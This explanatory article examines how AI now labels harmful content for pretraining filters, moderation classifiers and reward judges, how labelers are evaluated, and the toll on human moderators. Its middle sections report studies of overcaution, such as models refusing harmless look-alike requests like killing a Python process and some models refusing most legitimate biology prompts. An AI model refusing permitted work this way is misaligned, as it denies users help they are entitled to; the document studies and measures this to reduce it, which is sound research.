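# Which harmful-content judgments should stay with humans when AI labels the rest

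## Where harmful-content labels are used and why AI now makes many of them

Harmful-content labeling means deciding whether a piece of text, an image or a conversation breaks a set of written rules, called the policy, and recording the verdict, called a label. The labeler can be a person or a model. Online platforms need labels to decide what to take down. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also need them to help determine what a model learns and which requests it declines.

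People used to make nearly all of these judgments. Models now make many of them, and at some stages of some projects they make them all. Whether this is good depends on which judgments the models make, and therefore on what the labels are for.

### Three uses for a label

Developers use harm labels to choose the documents a model learns from, to build separate programs that screen content, and to reward or penalize a model's own answers. One item can pass through all three. Suppose someone recovering from self-harm writes a long post on a public forum describing in graphic detail what they did and how. The post is upsetting to read and hard to classify, because the same paragraphs could comfort one reader and show another how to self-harm.

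A labeler first handles the post when a developer gathers web pages for pretraining, the long opening stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The collection is too large for people to read, so software scores it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described how Anthropic tried this on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model scored every document for harmfulness, and the team deleted those that scored above a cutoff. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, a model trained on the filtered collection scored 30.8%, compared with 33.7% without the filter. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project first checked documents against a list of blocked terms, which takes less computation than scoring them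 with a model. About 90% of documents passed this check, and only those with two or more of the terms went on to a small classifier (a program that sorts content into categories).

Models often write or label the examples used to train such a filter, too. EleutherAI trained its classifier partly on text that a language model had written for the purpose. For *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), researchers had a language model label three million web pages, then trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on a selection of those pages. If such a filter labels the forum post harmful, the developer's software drops it, and the new model is trained on neither the method nor the account of recovery it contains.

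The post may turn up again years later, when a user pastes it into a chatbot or an app's comment box. A screening classifier can check it there before anyone sees it or any model answers. An early example for general use was the free Moderation endpoint in OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), which detects sexual, hateful and violent text and text that promotes self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers traditionally train such classifiers on thousands of examples that staff collect and label safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier is not given the policy and infers what counts as unsafe from the examples, so a mistaken label on one recovery story can change how it classifies similar ones.

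OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input along with the content. Internally, the company combines the two designs. For self-harm and biology, small, fast classifiers first flag content that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then sorts it into detailed categories to determine how the system should respond.

The third use comes after pretraining, when the developer teaches the model how to behave. The model answers risky requests, a labeler scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model toward answers that score well. Someone might ask a chatbot to repeat the method in the forum post, or ask it whether the post breaks a forum's rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example OpenAI policy under which the model should decline the first request with an empathetic apology but comply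 with the second, because classifying harmful text is a legitimate task.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring rule for an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. If a request is harmless, the judge passes an answer and fails a refusal. If the request is harmful, it fails an answer and passes either a refusal or a "pivot" to something safer. Whether an answer or a refusal passes therefore depends on whether the request counts as harmful.

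The choice of labeler can affect how a trained model behaves. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared a rule-based labeler with an AI judge on the same 443 training pairs and found that they disagreed on 93. Models trained on the judge's labels refused benign requests about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on the rule-based labels, with no detectable difference in how often they refused toxic requests.

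### How to tell whether a labeler is any good

Developers check a labeler by comparing its output with a gold set, a small collection of examples that people have labeled carefully. In a hypothetical gold set of 1,000 posts, experts consider 100 harmful, and a model labels the same posts without seeing the experts' labels.

| | Model: harmful | Model: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
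| Experts: acceptable | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Lowering the cutoff for a flag usually raises recall and lowers precision. Which matters more depends on the job. A first-stage filter needs high recall because nobody reviews what it lets through, while a system that deletes posts without review needs high precision. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines the two into one number.

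Precision and recall need different evidence. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove. This checked the filter's precision but gave no estimate of its recall, because the documents it missed are among the unflagged ones, which nobody sampled.

Raw agreement in the table is 94%, which flatters the model. Most posts are acceptable, so a labeler that approved everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If the model and the experts had given out labels independently, at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on 12% × 10% plus 88% × 90% of posts, which comes to 80.4%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the labeler covers:

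κ = (94 − 80.4) / (100 − 80.4) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is what the labeler that approves everything would get.

Models now come close to human labelers on easy questions. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), the best of seven automated labelers matched human labels on 95.1% of 2,250 chatbot answers, with a kappa of 0.90, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%. The labelers only had to decide whether each answer contained a refusal, which a careful reader can usually tell from the text.

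Averages can also hide low agreement on difficult items. For *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator labeled chatbot answers without seeing the automated labels. The annotator agreed with the automated judge on 93 of 100 answers drawn at random, for a kappa of 0.85. They agreed on only 15 of 25 more answers, which the researchers drew from categories where the judge had to tell a safe response from a failure to understand the request. With so few answers and one annotator, that 60% is a rough figure, but the gap is wide enough to make the 93% a poor guide to agreement on harder items.

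A labeler is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it reports 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. In the same audit, the AI judge reported high confidence on every answer, including those where the annotator disagreed, and the researchers did not use its confidence reports in labeling.

These scores all depend on who labeled the test set. HarmFormer's F1 score of 85% comes from test pages that a language model labeled, so it measures agreement with that model and only indirectly with people. Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. A classifier that worked from written instructions scored highest on that synthetic test, with an F1 of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step to the real filter, the resulting model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly.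 They suspected that real web pages differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt.

### From crowd workers to AI judges

Before 2022, developers usually taught chatbots about harm by showing crowd workers two answers and asking which was less harmful. These projects typically used tens of thousands of comparisons. Anthropic got mixed results. The workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the assistant trained on their choices often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation.

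*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human workers with a model for all the harm labels. The model compared answers under about ten written principles. People still labeled helpfulness, wrote many of the prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, and judged the finished assistants. They preferred these assistants to ones trained on human harm labels. Bai and colleagues described the principles as fairly ad hoc and wanted a wider group to rewrite them. They also warned that this kind of supervision means automating decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them.

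OpenAI applied the idea to platforms in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts label a small gold set, GPT-4 labels the same items from the policy text, and the experts study the disagreements and clarify the policy until they are satisfied. GPT-4, or a smaller model trained on its labels, then labels most of the content. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. In the Google study *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Thomas, Kelley and colleagues pointed out that in OpenAI's results, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as reviewers with limited training but worse than expert reviewers.

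By 2024, people did very little of the labeling in some projects. Mu and colleagues hand-labeled 518 answers to tune the AI grader that would score the rest. The largest model they tried as a grader was right about 94% of the time on those 518 answers, and the smallest about 44%.

The laboratories' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe a mix of human and automated labeling. At Reflection AI, automated filters clean the pretraining data, an AI judge removes training examples that comply with harmful requests or refuse benign ones, and a judge provides the reward in reinforcement learning. People mostly supply some of the prompts and many of the attempts to trick the model. OpenAI trained the reasoning model behind its screening system by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts, so human labels are still the standard there. Google DeepMind lists human-preference data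 among the training material in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, while the development safety results in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations.

Anthropic still pays a large human workforce. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists choosing between answers, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing a risk report the company published in August, reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms over eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. To check later whether anyone had misused that access for biological weapons work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams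 or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the exercises, so the model did nearly all of the reading even though Anthropic had many people available.

### Why the work moved, and the borderline cases with it

Developers' main reasons for the change include cost and the harm that steady exposure to disturbing material does to the people who review it. Thomas and colleagues compared a commercial labeling service's price of $0.08 an item with what Google and Microsoft then charged for their models. Their rough estimate, based on list prices, was that human labeling cost roughly 100 times as much. Policy changes can add to the cost of human labeling, since a new rule can mean paying people to label old items again. Heavy use of models also costs money. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent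 launches.

The remaining reason is consistency. Reviewers read the same policy differently, and some take longer than others to adjust when it changes. Mu and colleagues report that when annotators in their work at OpenAI ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm, some favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

None of these reasons requires giving up human judgment on difficult items, and the early proposals kept it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that automation would let people concentrate on "complex edge cases", and Thomas and colleagues likewise wanted models to make the clear decisions and leave borderline content to human experts. The worry is that in practice AI labels the borderline cases too.

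Reflection AI's training prompts range from harmless through gray-area to harmful, but its scoring rule has only two classes, so each gray-area prompt must be assigned to one of them before the judge can score an answer. The team also removed tasks that the model already handled reliably, so the model learned from the judge's verdicts on those it did not yet handle reliably. People may have had a say earlier, through the prompts that vendors supplied, but the published procedure includes no step at which a person rules on a gray-area case.

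Consistency is also less valuable here than it seems. Mu and colleagues objected that broad principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, leave the model much discretion over what counts as harmful. If the policy doesn't settle whether a graphic recovery story is acceptable, two human reviewers may well disagree about it, and the people who wrote the policy can see from their disagreement that something is missing. A single model can give the same answer to every such story, and then the gap goes unnoticed unless someone compares those answers with human ones.

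## How labels on borderline requests shape when a model refuses

A label on a borderline request helps set the point at which a model starts refusing, so it also affects how the model handles similar requests that nobody has labeled. A very simple filter shows why labels near that point matter so much.

Suppose a developer scores requests for severity from 0 to 10, and the filter refuses everything above some cutoff. Labelers have marked items scored 3 or below as acceptable and items scored 8 or above as harmful, but have labeled nothing in between. Any cutoff between 3 and 8 fits those labels, and adding more labels at 1 or 9 would not narrow that range.

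Then someone labels one item at 5. The cutoff must lie between 5 and 8 if the label is "acceptable", and between 3 and 5 if it is "harmful". A training method that picks the middle of the remaining range would put the cutoff at 6.5 in the first case and at 4 in the second, so this one label decides how the filter treats a quarter of the scale. Active learning, which selects the items most worth labeling, often looks for items in this gap.

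A mistake at 5 has just as much effect. If the policy puts the line at 7 and a labeler wrongly marks the item at 5 harmful, the cutoff drops to 4, and the filter over-refuses by declining everything between 4 and 7. A mistaken "harmful" at 1 does less damage because it conflicts with all the "acceptable" labels around it, and a training method that tolerates a few outliers will ignore it.

### Where the single scale breaks down

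Requests for the same fact in nearly the same words can have different purposes. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult because a patient has taken extra tablets, and someone else asks the same thing after writing that they cannot go on. A scale based on topic and wording puts both requests at the same point, so no cutoff can separate them. The model has to infer each person's purpose from the rest of the message. A policy might call for answering the nurse directly, and for giving the other person support and emergency contacts without stating the dangerous amount.

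Requests vary in many ways at once, so a label on a borderline request determines the refusal boundary only for similar requests. A correct label on the nurse's question does little to help the model judge a security researcher's question about malware. A developer therefore needs a few good labels for each kind of borderline request that matters, which can add up to a lot of labels.

A model can also refuse more or less often when no label has changed. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, put safe but dangerous-sounding questions to Meta's Llama 2, with and without its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The model fully refused 38% of the questions with the prompt and 14% without it. A user's intent may also become clear only over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm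 and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, so a label on any one message would miss that intent.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Researchers noticed over-refusal early. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions, most of them paired with a refusal, to 20,000 everyday instructions with answers, and trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on each mixture. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 safe questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Everyday instructions still outnumbered safety examples ten to one, but few of them looked dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues suspected the training set had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On the severity scale, that would mean many labels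 at the two ends and hardly any in the gap between them.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation of how this happens. When a model learns to refuse a prompt *x*, the chance that it refuses another prompt *x′* changes too, roughly in proportion to a similarity score *K*:

ΔP(refuse *x′*) ∝ K(*x′*, *x*)

*K* is high for two prompts when training on either would adjust the model's internal settings in much the same direction. In a comparison of 25 harmful prompts with 25 harmless look-alikes, *K* between the two groups was high and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Training the model to refuse a question about killing a person therefore also makes it more likely to refuse a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. In one small model, the probability of refusal temporarily reached about 10% even on ordinary prompts.

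In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71% of the harmless versions, but only 45% of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to be much less like the originals. So the model refused less often as requests became less like the harmful examples, though the rate fell slowly.

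### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest has 250 safe questions of ten types, including ones that use words with two meanings and ones about violence in video games or definitions of crimes. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing the safe questions as little as possible, such as from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. When Röttger and colleagues ran the test in 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, most of them about the private details of fictional characters.

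XSTest has since become easy for models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, refuses 2% of its safe questions. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had already noted that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them, and they built a much larger test automatically. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five that should be harmless, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on each rewritten request, which was kept if most of them called it safe. The benchmark has 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order).

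OR-Bench itself used AI to label borderline prompts. In a check against expert labels, its three-model vote passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe, twice the rate for a human expert. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That is a small share of the 80,000 prompts, but the hard subset consists of prompts that models refused. Selecting for refusals would tend to collect any harmful prompts the vote missed, so some of the subset's "over-refusals" may be correct. The choice of voters also mattered, and the team left out Claude 3 Opus because it was more conservative and agreed less with the other models. They also tried human workers, who did worse than the vote, apparently because they lacked the specialist knowledge that many of the prompts required.

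Refusal rates vary widely among newer models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models the same biology research prompts. Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6% of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as plainly legitimate requests. Across all models, another 16% of responses complied in part, which a simple count of refusals leaves out.

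OpenAI and Anthropic publish less comparable results. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but it shows this comparison in a chart, without a refusal rate. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A month earlier, it had found the familiar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. So recent models can improve on both safety and over-refusal at once, though not all do.

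### Training on contrasting pairs

If harmless requests can lie so close to harmful ones, an obvious remedy is to train on both. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B on political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted the model to refuse requests for manipulation and propaganda but answer factual questions about the same election. Training on about 40,000 refusals alone raised refusals of the manipulative requests from 9% to 85%, but also raised refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

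From each harmful request, they then generated a pair of prompts, a harmful paraphrase that the model should refuse and a harmless counterpart on the same topic that it should answer. In one comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to the training data and tested the model on pairs it had not seen, with 1,539 prompts of each kind.

Xue and colleagues similarly trained one model on harmful requests plus 248 of their edited, harmless versions, and another on the same harmful requests plus about 22,000 everyday instructions. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that used 250 safe XSTest questions and 500 harmful prompts to move the model's internal representations of the two groups further apart.

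| Study and model | Comparison | Harmless look-alikes refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | No harmless counterparts → about 5,000 | 32.9% → 4.2% | 91.9% → 87.7% |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 | 22,000 everyday examples → 248 matched ones | 98.5% → 57.1% | 91.8% → 74.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | No separating stage → separating stage | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% (safe responses) |

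In numbers of prompts, the first row means that the model wrongly refused about 507 harmless prompts without the counterparts and 64 with them. But it also stopped refusing 64 harmful prompts that it had refused before. That trade may be worth making when the prompts involve political slogans, but a serious mistake when they involve biological weapons.

The second row comes from a reinforcement learning run. In the study's main run, the model trained on everyday instructions refused 96% of grade-school math problems. Its failure went far beyond borderline requests, so the comparison makes the alternative look better than it should. In the reinforcement learning run, both models answered all the math problems, and the gap on OR-Bench's hard prompts remained. But training on the 248 matched examples made the model noticeably easier to misuse, and it still refused more than half of the hard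 prompts.

Xue and colleagues also varied how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. As the resemblance weakened, refusals on a set of everyday user questions rose from 21% to 55% and then to 60%, while the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 8% to about 4%. This is the most direct evidence that the number of examples is not all that matters, and that their closeness to the line between harmless and harmful matters too.

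Good labels on borderline requests do not always reduce needless refusals, though. When Lu and colleagues added the 250 safe questions to ordinary safety training, refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B and did not change for Llama 3 8B. The separating stage lowered refusals to 29% and 15%, respectively, but made the answers somewhat worse. Both methods used the same labels for those questions, so the difference came from how the training used them. All three studies used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may separate purpose from wording more easily.

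### What a wrong label near the line does

These experiments changed which examples a model learned from. None of them flipped labels on borderline requests in one training set, flipped the same number on clear-cut requests in another, and compared the resulting models. The claim that errors on borderline requests do more damage is therefore an inference.

*Safety for Whom?* partially tests the effect of label quality. The researchers did not check the answers in their first set of 5,000 harmless counterparts. For a second set with nearly the same prompts, they used a classifier to confirm that none of the answers were refusals. Switching to the checked set did not bring the rise in unsafe answers seen with a similar replacement elsewhere in the study, but the researchers caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking. The classifier also did not assess whether a request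 should be answered, and the researchers call the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information a choice rather than a fact.

More direct evidence comes from *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, which compares a rule-based labeler with an AI judge. The examples stayed the same and only the labels changed, so changing the labels alone can shift refusals. The comparison doesn't show which labeler was right or how much of the shift came from borderline pairs.

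The inference about errors rests mostly on the similarity formula. If a labeler wrongly marks the nurse's question for refusal, the error should spread most to the most similar requests, which are other clinicians' questions. The direction of this effect seems fairly safe to assume, but its size is unknown and probably depends partly on the pattern of mistakes. If several people label such questions and one slips, the correct labels nearby can outweigh the error, but there are no correct labels nearby if a single model misreads the policy and marks every nurse's question the same way.

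### Grading the answer instead of the request

So far the model has had two options, to answer or to refuse. In August 2025 OpenAI moved away from this binary choice with "safe-completions", a training method it used for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the binary choice using two requests for identical technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's earlier o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded a little more suspicious. If the details were dangerous, the refusal gave little protection, because a user could still get them by wording the request neutrally.

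The new method grades what the model writes. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness, *h*, and another scores its safety under the policy, *s*, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not usable instructions. In a made-up example, full instructions score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, so the reward is 0.1. An overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, so the reward is 0.6, and the model learns to give the overview. A refusal can also score well if the model explains why it refused and offers useful alternatives.

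Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe-completions and one with conventional refusals, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader found the safe-completion model more helpful overall and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models' answers to 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

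Safe-completions soften the refusal boundary but still require lines to be drawn. The test is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", so the answer itself needs a line between an overview and usable detail. The request also still matters, because the model should refuse even otherwise allowed information if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

In the paracetamol example, a chatbot cannot check that the nurse is a nurse. It could safely tell either person that an overdose needs urgent medical attention and how to reach a poison center. But the nurse wanted a figure, and someone still has to decide whether the answer may include it. That decision is arguably harder than labeling the request, because the labeler has to know how much the detail would help someone do harm. Small errors may matter less, though. A grader that scores an answer's safety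 at 0.7 when it should be 0.9 lowers the reward somewhat, while a pass-or-fail judge can reduce a full reward to zero.

Other developers' methods keep a firmer boundary between requests a model answers and requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps that boundary in place but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the model's refusals. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 that can block a cybersecurity request outright. They allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block them in compiled programs, where attackers do them more often, even though some people have innocent reasons for them. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and expects more false alarms than with Claude Opus 5.

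The refusal boundary can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a more conservative boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and stricter thresholds on several topics, including eating disorders and sexual content, to users it believes are under 18. A borderline question about extreme dieting may then need different labels for an adult and a 15-year-old.

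## Filtering disturbing material before people see it

A person has to read a borderline item to label it well, but the queues that contain borderline items also contain depictions of beheadings, animal cruelty and child abuse. Filtering a queue before people see it can save them time by removing harmless items, or protect them by removing the most disturbing ones. A filter that saves a lot of time may not reduce the amount of disturbing material people see.

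### What the work does to reviewers

The best-known clinical evidence comes from Nairobi, where Facebook's parent company, Meta, hired the outsourcing firm Sama to moderate posts from sub-Saharan Africa. Dr. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that a law firm filed the medical reports in court in December 2024. The other conditions included generalized anxiety and major depression, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

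PTSD involves unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, persistent fear or guilt, and constant alertness. Gonzalez and Matias (2025) explain in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* that people can develop it through repeated exposure to the details of a traumatic event, even if they were not present.

The Kenyan diagnoses show that some people who had done this work were seriously ill. They can't show how common such illness is among moderators, because they came out of a lawsuit, and people who sue are probably in worse health than those who don't. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of PTSD in a moderator seen by psychiatrists in Barcelona. This adds a diagnosis from outside the Kenyan dispute, but a single case can't establish the rate either.

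Surveys reach moderators who have not sued, but they rely on self-reports. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. Their average score on the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, was 21.9, and 55% scored in the range for moderate-to-severe or severe distress, which starts at about 20.

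Moderators elsewhere had much lower scores. Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) describes a survey of 160 workers at an international moderation company. Their average CORE-10 score was 10.7, and just over a quarter showed moderate to severe distress. The averages are safer to compare than the percentages, because the two teams may have used different cutoffs for "moderate to severe".

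Some of the gap may come from differences between the samples. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62% of their respondents had already left the job. The Middlesex sample came from one company that offered its staff a dedicated wellbeing service. The questionnaire, the CORE-10, is also a problem. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations and found serious gaps in testing in the regions where content review is common. Researchers have tested a longer version of the CORE-10 in Kenya, but the African respondents came from 12 countries.

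Filtering can reduce only the distress that comes from the material itself, so its benefit depends on how large that share is. Abdelkadir and colleagues estimated the effects of several factors together, and measured how often people saw distressing content on a seven-step scale. Each step up was associated with 0.9 more points on the CORE-10, a difference of about 5.4 points between rare exposure and exposure several times a day. Among former moderators, those who had found other work scored about 4 points lower than those who had not. These are associations from a single survey, and distress can also make it harder to find a job.

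In interviews, moderators described problems that filtering would not solve. Some said recruiters had presented the job as customer service or translation. Others had moved to Kenya on short work permits that expired, leaving them afraid of the police and unable to visit their families.

Personal testimony can show what a score leaves out. James Oyange, a former moderator in Nairobi, said he would look at strangers in the street and wonder whether they could do what he had seen people do in the videos (Cockerell, 2025, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*).

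Most of the evidence about people who label data for AI developers is testimony. Sama's workers also labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to help make ChatGPT safer. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. Only 23% of those surveyed had health insurance from their employer, which reflects their access to care rather than how many were ill.

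Filtering incoming material can't do much to protect red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. As *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out, they have to think up the harmful requests themselves and then document what the model produces.

Other workers encounter disturbing material in jobs unrelated to safety. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) draws on a cache of internal documents about contractors who review images edited by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They number at least in the hundreds. They compare edited images and choose the better one, and are instructed to trust their first impression. Many of the requests are sexual, and some involve photographs of real women who may never have agreed to the edit. Contractors also reported pro-anorexia content and a request that seemed designed to produce a suggestive image of young girls.

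The documents and one anonymous worker's account establish what these contractors see, but Cox had no measurements of their health. These contractors were not hired to judge harm, so a company that filtered only its moderation queues would not have protected them.

The Kenyan disputes continue. Thirty former Meta moderators sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings in 2026, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down. A week later, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation. The group objects that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor rather than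 the platform that benefits from their work.

### Blurring, grayscale and limits on exposure

Making disturbing images less vivid is an obvious precaution for people who have to look at them. Facebook lets its moderators blur pictures or turn them gray. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested whether this helps.

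In the first experiment, 309 online workers judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, against rules modeled on Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see the images unmodified, blurred or in grayscale. Afterward, the workers read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind.

Neither blurring nor grayscale made a detectable difference to mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. For mood and anxiety, the results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the modifications had no effect than if they had one. Participants who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why the blur didn't help, though the experiment could not test that explanation.

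In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% picked unmodified images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurring or grayscale fared no better, and they rated their intrusive memories as somewhat more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen those formats. Even so, most of them believed the modified images had affected them less. Moderators surveyed by their company could therefore report that blurring helped even if it had no effect.

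An earlier trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, summarized by Lewitzka and colleagues, had the advantage of using working moderators. They reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then grayscale or blurred ones for two more. Positive mood rose among the 76 who used grayscale and fell among the 37 who used blurring, which they found frustrating. Negative mood didn't change in either group. Since the moderators knew which images they were seeing, the improvement with grayscale may reflect their expectations. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended the task in a better mood than people who saw unblurred images, so control over each image may matter more than the blur.

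This evidence doesn't settle what would happen over months of real work. Only about 6% of the participants in the two 2026 experiments had any moderation experience, and participants saw 32 still images, while a professional might see hundreds of items, including video. But the experiments do undercut the idea that hiding some of the detail is enough.

Mental techniques have worked no better, at least in *No evidence of protection*, which tested whether imagining bulletproof glass in front of the content protected people. The evidence on workplace support is mixed. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, turning to colleagues for support was linked to lower distress, but using wellbeing services was not. Middlesex University reported that a dedicated service made a real difference. These findings may differ partly because of what was measured, since about 61% of moderators in the Middlesex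 survey said the service made them feel valued or heard, which people can feel while still being unwell.

The remaining option is to show people less of the material. The case for limiting exposure rests on surveys in which moderators who see graphic content more often report more distress, though the surveys don't identify a safe daily amount. Current workloads leave plenty of room to cut. Gonzalez and Matias cite one platform that required moderators to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each. A company could lower such quotas immediately, but it would have to hire more people or review less. Filtering appeals to companies because it seems to reduce exposure without requiring either.

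### Five ways to share a queue with a model

The most detailed public account of such filtering is the Google study by Thomas and colleagues, published at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They started with 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already labeled. 10,000 comments violated each of the policies on hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation, and the remaining 10,000 violated none.

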